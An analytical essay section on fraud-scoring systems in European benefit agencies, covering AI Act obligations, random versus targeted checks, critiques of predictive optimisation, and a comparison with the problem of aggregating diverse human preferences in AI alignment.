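The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It classes a system as high-risk if a public authority uses it to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this classification to software that flags applications for possible fraud, even if a person then investigates. The Commission reasons that a flag exposes an applicant to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. This contradicts the Swedish agency's view that being selected is not a disadvantage.

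Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks and look for bias in their data, among other duties. Public bodies have a separate duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 27*, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use such a system. They must describe how they will use it, who may be affected, what harm those people could suffer, how staff will supervise it and what will happen if something goes wrong.

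The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. A system already in use by then must comply only if its design changes significantly, but public authorities must make all their high-risk systems comply by 2 August 2030. If the French fund's model counts as an AI system, the fund could use it for more than four years after its launch without meeting these duties, as long as its design did not change significantly.

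The same amendments remove an obstacle to measuring bias. The original Act let the providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The new version extends this permission to the organisations that use the systems. Several Swedish agencies had been unsure whether data protection law allowed such checks. Agencies would still have to obtain the data, which many do not hold.

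Some of the most harmful systems might not be covered. In *La protection juridique contre la discrimination algorithmique en Europe*, a 2025 report for the Council of Europe, Xenidis points out that some automated decision systems lack the autonomy and adaptability to count as AI but can still discriminate. A fixed formula like the one for Dutch student grants, or an averaging rule like Australia's, could be excluded for this reason.

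Even where the Act applies, it does not specify which measure of fairness to use. In the first section's table, flags are equally reliable for both groups, but honest people in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged. One agency could record this gap as a risk, explain that equal precision matters more, and keep the system. Another could flag the same number of people in each group and record the risk that it now misses far more faulty claims in group A. Both would have identified who might suffer and how. Because agencies must assess risk, they have to reveal their choice, which a court or regulator can then challenge, but officials still have to decide which harm matters more.

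Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025) is a guide for the public bodies that enforce equality law. It lists unclear thresholds and the fit between fairness measures and the law among the problems that remain open. Under European discrimination law, whether a disadvantage is justified depends on the particular case. That flexibility is useful to a judge who has seen all the evidence, but it offers little help to a developer who wants a number in advance.

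### Choosing people at random

Random selection gives every claimant the same chance of a check, so nobody has to agree on which characteristics are suspicious. In May 2026, a Dutch state commission called for an end to data-driven profiling and proposed random samples or, where possible, checks on everyone. Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the commission's work on profiling, said in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) that research showed random sampling to be at least as effective as profiling.

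The Dutch cases do not support this claim if "effective" means finding more faults per check. The student finance agency's targeted checks were about ten times as likely to find misuse as its random ones, and Rotterdam put its model's advantage at 50%. Ghebreab also argued that governments define success too narrowly when they count only the people caught, and that they should consider justice, well-being and trust too. Random checks could do better by that standard, though these benefits are harder to measure.

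Cnaf, the French family benefits fund, estimates that 18% of all households and 31% of single parents have a lasting overpayment. Single parents are 16% of households but would get about half of the checks if the fund chose the 138,000 households with the highest scores. The fund has not published how often such checks find an overpayment, so the table's rough estimates assume that 60% do in every group.

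| 138,000 checks | All random | Half random, half targeted | All targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpayments found | 25,000 | 54,000 | 83,000 |
| Checks that find nothing | 113,000 | 84,000 | 55,000 |
| Single parents' share of checks | 16% | 33% | 50% |
| Single parents checked for nothing | 15,000 | 21,000 | 28,000 |

Targeting halves the number of needless checks overall but nearly doubles the number that single parents face. An even mix of targeted and random checks falls in between, and the random checks would also provide reliable data for testing the model.

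To find as many overpayments as targeting does (83,000), the fund would need about 460,000 random checks. About 51,000 of these would be needless checks on single parents, compared with 28,000 under targeting. Random selection would give single parents the same risk of being checked as everyone else, but it would reduce needless checks on them only if the fund accepted recovering less money.

Random selection has become a serious option in France because of the legal risk of targeting. The ethics committee's working group noted that the Council of Europe had been urging governments to abandon targeting models since 2017, and expected that the fund could hardly avoid debating random checks. Rotterdam and the Dutch student finance agency adopted random checks after suspending their scoring systems. Neither has shown how the change affected total overpayments, which is needed to compare any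 loss with the gain in equal treatment.

### Changing the task

An agency can also help people make fewer mistakes, which leaves less to detect and dispute. In the earlier French example, a household that reports 12 income figures a year has a 22% risk of a mistake, compared with 2% for one that reports a single figure. If pre-filled forms cut the chance of getting each figure wrong from 2% to 0.5%, those risks fall to about 6% and 0.5%. The gap shrinks from about 20 percentage points to about five without anybody choosing a fairness measure. But the ratio between the two risks hardly changes, so a model that ranks people by risk could still put the same households at the top.

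France's pre-filled income declarations will not have their full effect on checks until March 2027, because checks usually look back two years. Cnaf's working group expected many older kinds of check to become unnecessary, but it also expected local offices to spend the time saved on more checks chosen by the model and on serious fraud. The number of investigations may therefore not fall even if people make fewer mistakes. The fund did plan some relief for repeatedly checked households by extending the minimum interval between checks from 12 or 18 months to 24.

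When mistakes remain, an agency can respond to them more gently. El Aazani and colleagues wanted cities to treat an error first as a failure of the system and to correct it with the claimant. They pointed to the French *droit à l'erreur*, a legal right to make an administrative mistake in good faith, and suggested paying people a small sum to cooperate with a re-examination. They also warned that friendlier letters would not be enough if the procedure stayed the same.

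Softer consequences would have helped most in the Dutch childcare scandal. They also make disputes about selection less bitter, since people care less about who gets a visit that can only correct a form. They do not help against organised fraud, which an agency would still need some way of finding.

A more ambitious change would be to look for people who receive too little, as the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart suggested in Amsterdam. The European Commission's draft guidelines would make some versions of this easier. They would not classify a system as high-risk if it uses anonymised data to match people with suitable support and pre-fill their applications, but they would if it assesses whether a particular person is eligible. None of the ten systems was built to find underpayments, so they provide no evidence of how well this works. The agency would also still have to decide how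 to look for overpayments.

### Declining to predict

Some critics think governments should stop scoring people altogether. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls on all states to prohibit risk profiling in social security, policing and migration. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make the fullest academic case for caution about basing decisions about people on machine-learning predictions of their future outcomes. They reviewed 387 documents to find examples and studied eight closely, including the COMPAS score used in American courts.

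"Against Predictive Optimization" identifies seven recurring problems, most of which also appear in the benefit systems. An agency with an accurate prediction must still decide what to do about it, as the Dutch childcare repayments showed. The recorded outcome may differ from the one people care about, and the training data may differ from the cases the system is used on. These were Amsterdam's two main technical difficulties. Many social outcomes are hard to predict. Technical corrections cannot remove every disparity between groups, and people struggle to contest a statistical score. People also change their behaviour once they know what a system rewards or punishes. Agencies often give this as their reason for secrecy, but secrecy makes scores even harder to contest.

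Wang and colleagues conclude that these problems undermine the usual claims that such systems are accurate, fair and efficient, and that redesigning the systems rarely avoids the problems. They want developers to have to show that a system is not harmful. The Dutch commission similarly said that if a government still considers profiling necessary, it must first show that the profiling works and does not discriminate.

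One reply is that benefit scores differ from bail scores, because a bail score concerns something a defendant has not yet done, while a fraud score usually concerns a claim that is already right or wrong. An official can often find out which by looking at the documents, and the agency can use random checks to measure how well the model performs. This weakens the objection that the outcome is unpredictable. Random checks are also a known remedy for at least two of the other problems, poor labels and unrepresentative training data, though few agencies have paid for them.

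Defenders of scoring can also ask what would replace it, since staff in Amsterdam and at the Dutch student finance agency treated groups unequally too. An agency that drops its model and returns to hunches is still predicting, but without statistics. This argument does not apply to random selection or checks on everyone, so both sides need to say which alternative they mean.

The consequences for claimants also matter. A system that does modestly better than chance may justify asking someone for a payslip, but hardly justifies searching their home. A complete ban would rule out both uses. Requiring the agency to prove its case before using a system seems easier to defend, and several of the ten systems, including Robodebt and Smart Check, would probably have failed that test.

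### Whose values an AI system should follow

Researchers who try to align AI systems with human values face a related problem, since people disagree about how those systems should behave. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020) argued that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to discover the one true morality and build it into machines.

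In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's judgements of which answer is better. Conitzer and colleagues point out that somebody must decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the replies.

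The last step can be difficult even with three voters. Suppose they vote on which fairness measure an agency should equalise:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | False positive rate | Share flagged | Precision |
| Campaigner | Share flagged | Precision | False positive rate |
| Auditor | Precision | False positive rate | Share flagged |

Two of the three prefer the false positive rate to the share flagged, two prefer the share flagged to precision, and two prefer precision to the false positive rate. Whichever measure the agency picks, a majority prefers another. The result then depends on the voting procedure, such as which pair is voted on first, and therefore on whoever designs that procedure.

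*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways an AI model could avoid imposing a single view. It could present the range of reasonable answers, answer from the perspective a user asks for, or give each answer as often as a particular population would.

Later work has examined what happens when developers combine preferences anyway. Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, proved that common training methods can produce a model that serves users much worse on average than the best available one, partly because a choice between two answers does not show how strongly someone feels. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) relates people's preferences to characteristics such as age, education and familiarity with language models. One of its analyses found a difference between people with and without a graduate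 degree, but detected no difference by employment status. A developer who breaks down opinions only by standard characteristics like these could easily miss a divide such as the one between claimants and non-claimants.

The comparison with benefit systems holds for this part of the problem. In both settings, the people with the most to lose may not be the easiest to survey, and averaging can hide their objections. Records of past judgements can also mislead in both, because a caseworker's "fraud" label and a rater's preferred answer depend on the question, the instructions and who was asked.

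Most of the remedies that Sorensen and colleagues describe would not work for a benefit agency. A chatbot can give two users different answers to a moral question, and both may be satisfied, but an agency cannot let each claimant choose the rule for deciding whom to investigate, because investigators who leave one person alone will visit another. The agency also could not sensibly apply each fairness measure in proportion to its public support, since a claimant's chance of being investigated would then depend on which measure was in use that day.

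Benefit agencies have an advantage over a company with users all over the world, because a legislature can choose the rule, a court can overturn it, and voters can replace the people responsible. Amsterdam's elected councillors could have decided what Smart Check was for, but they had little say in it.
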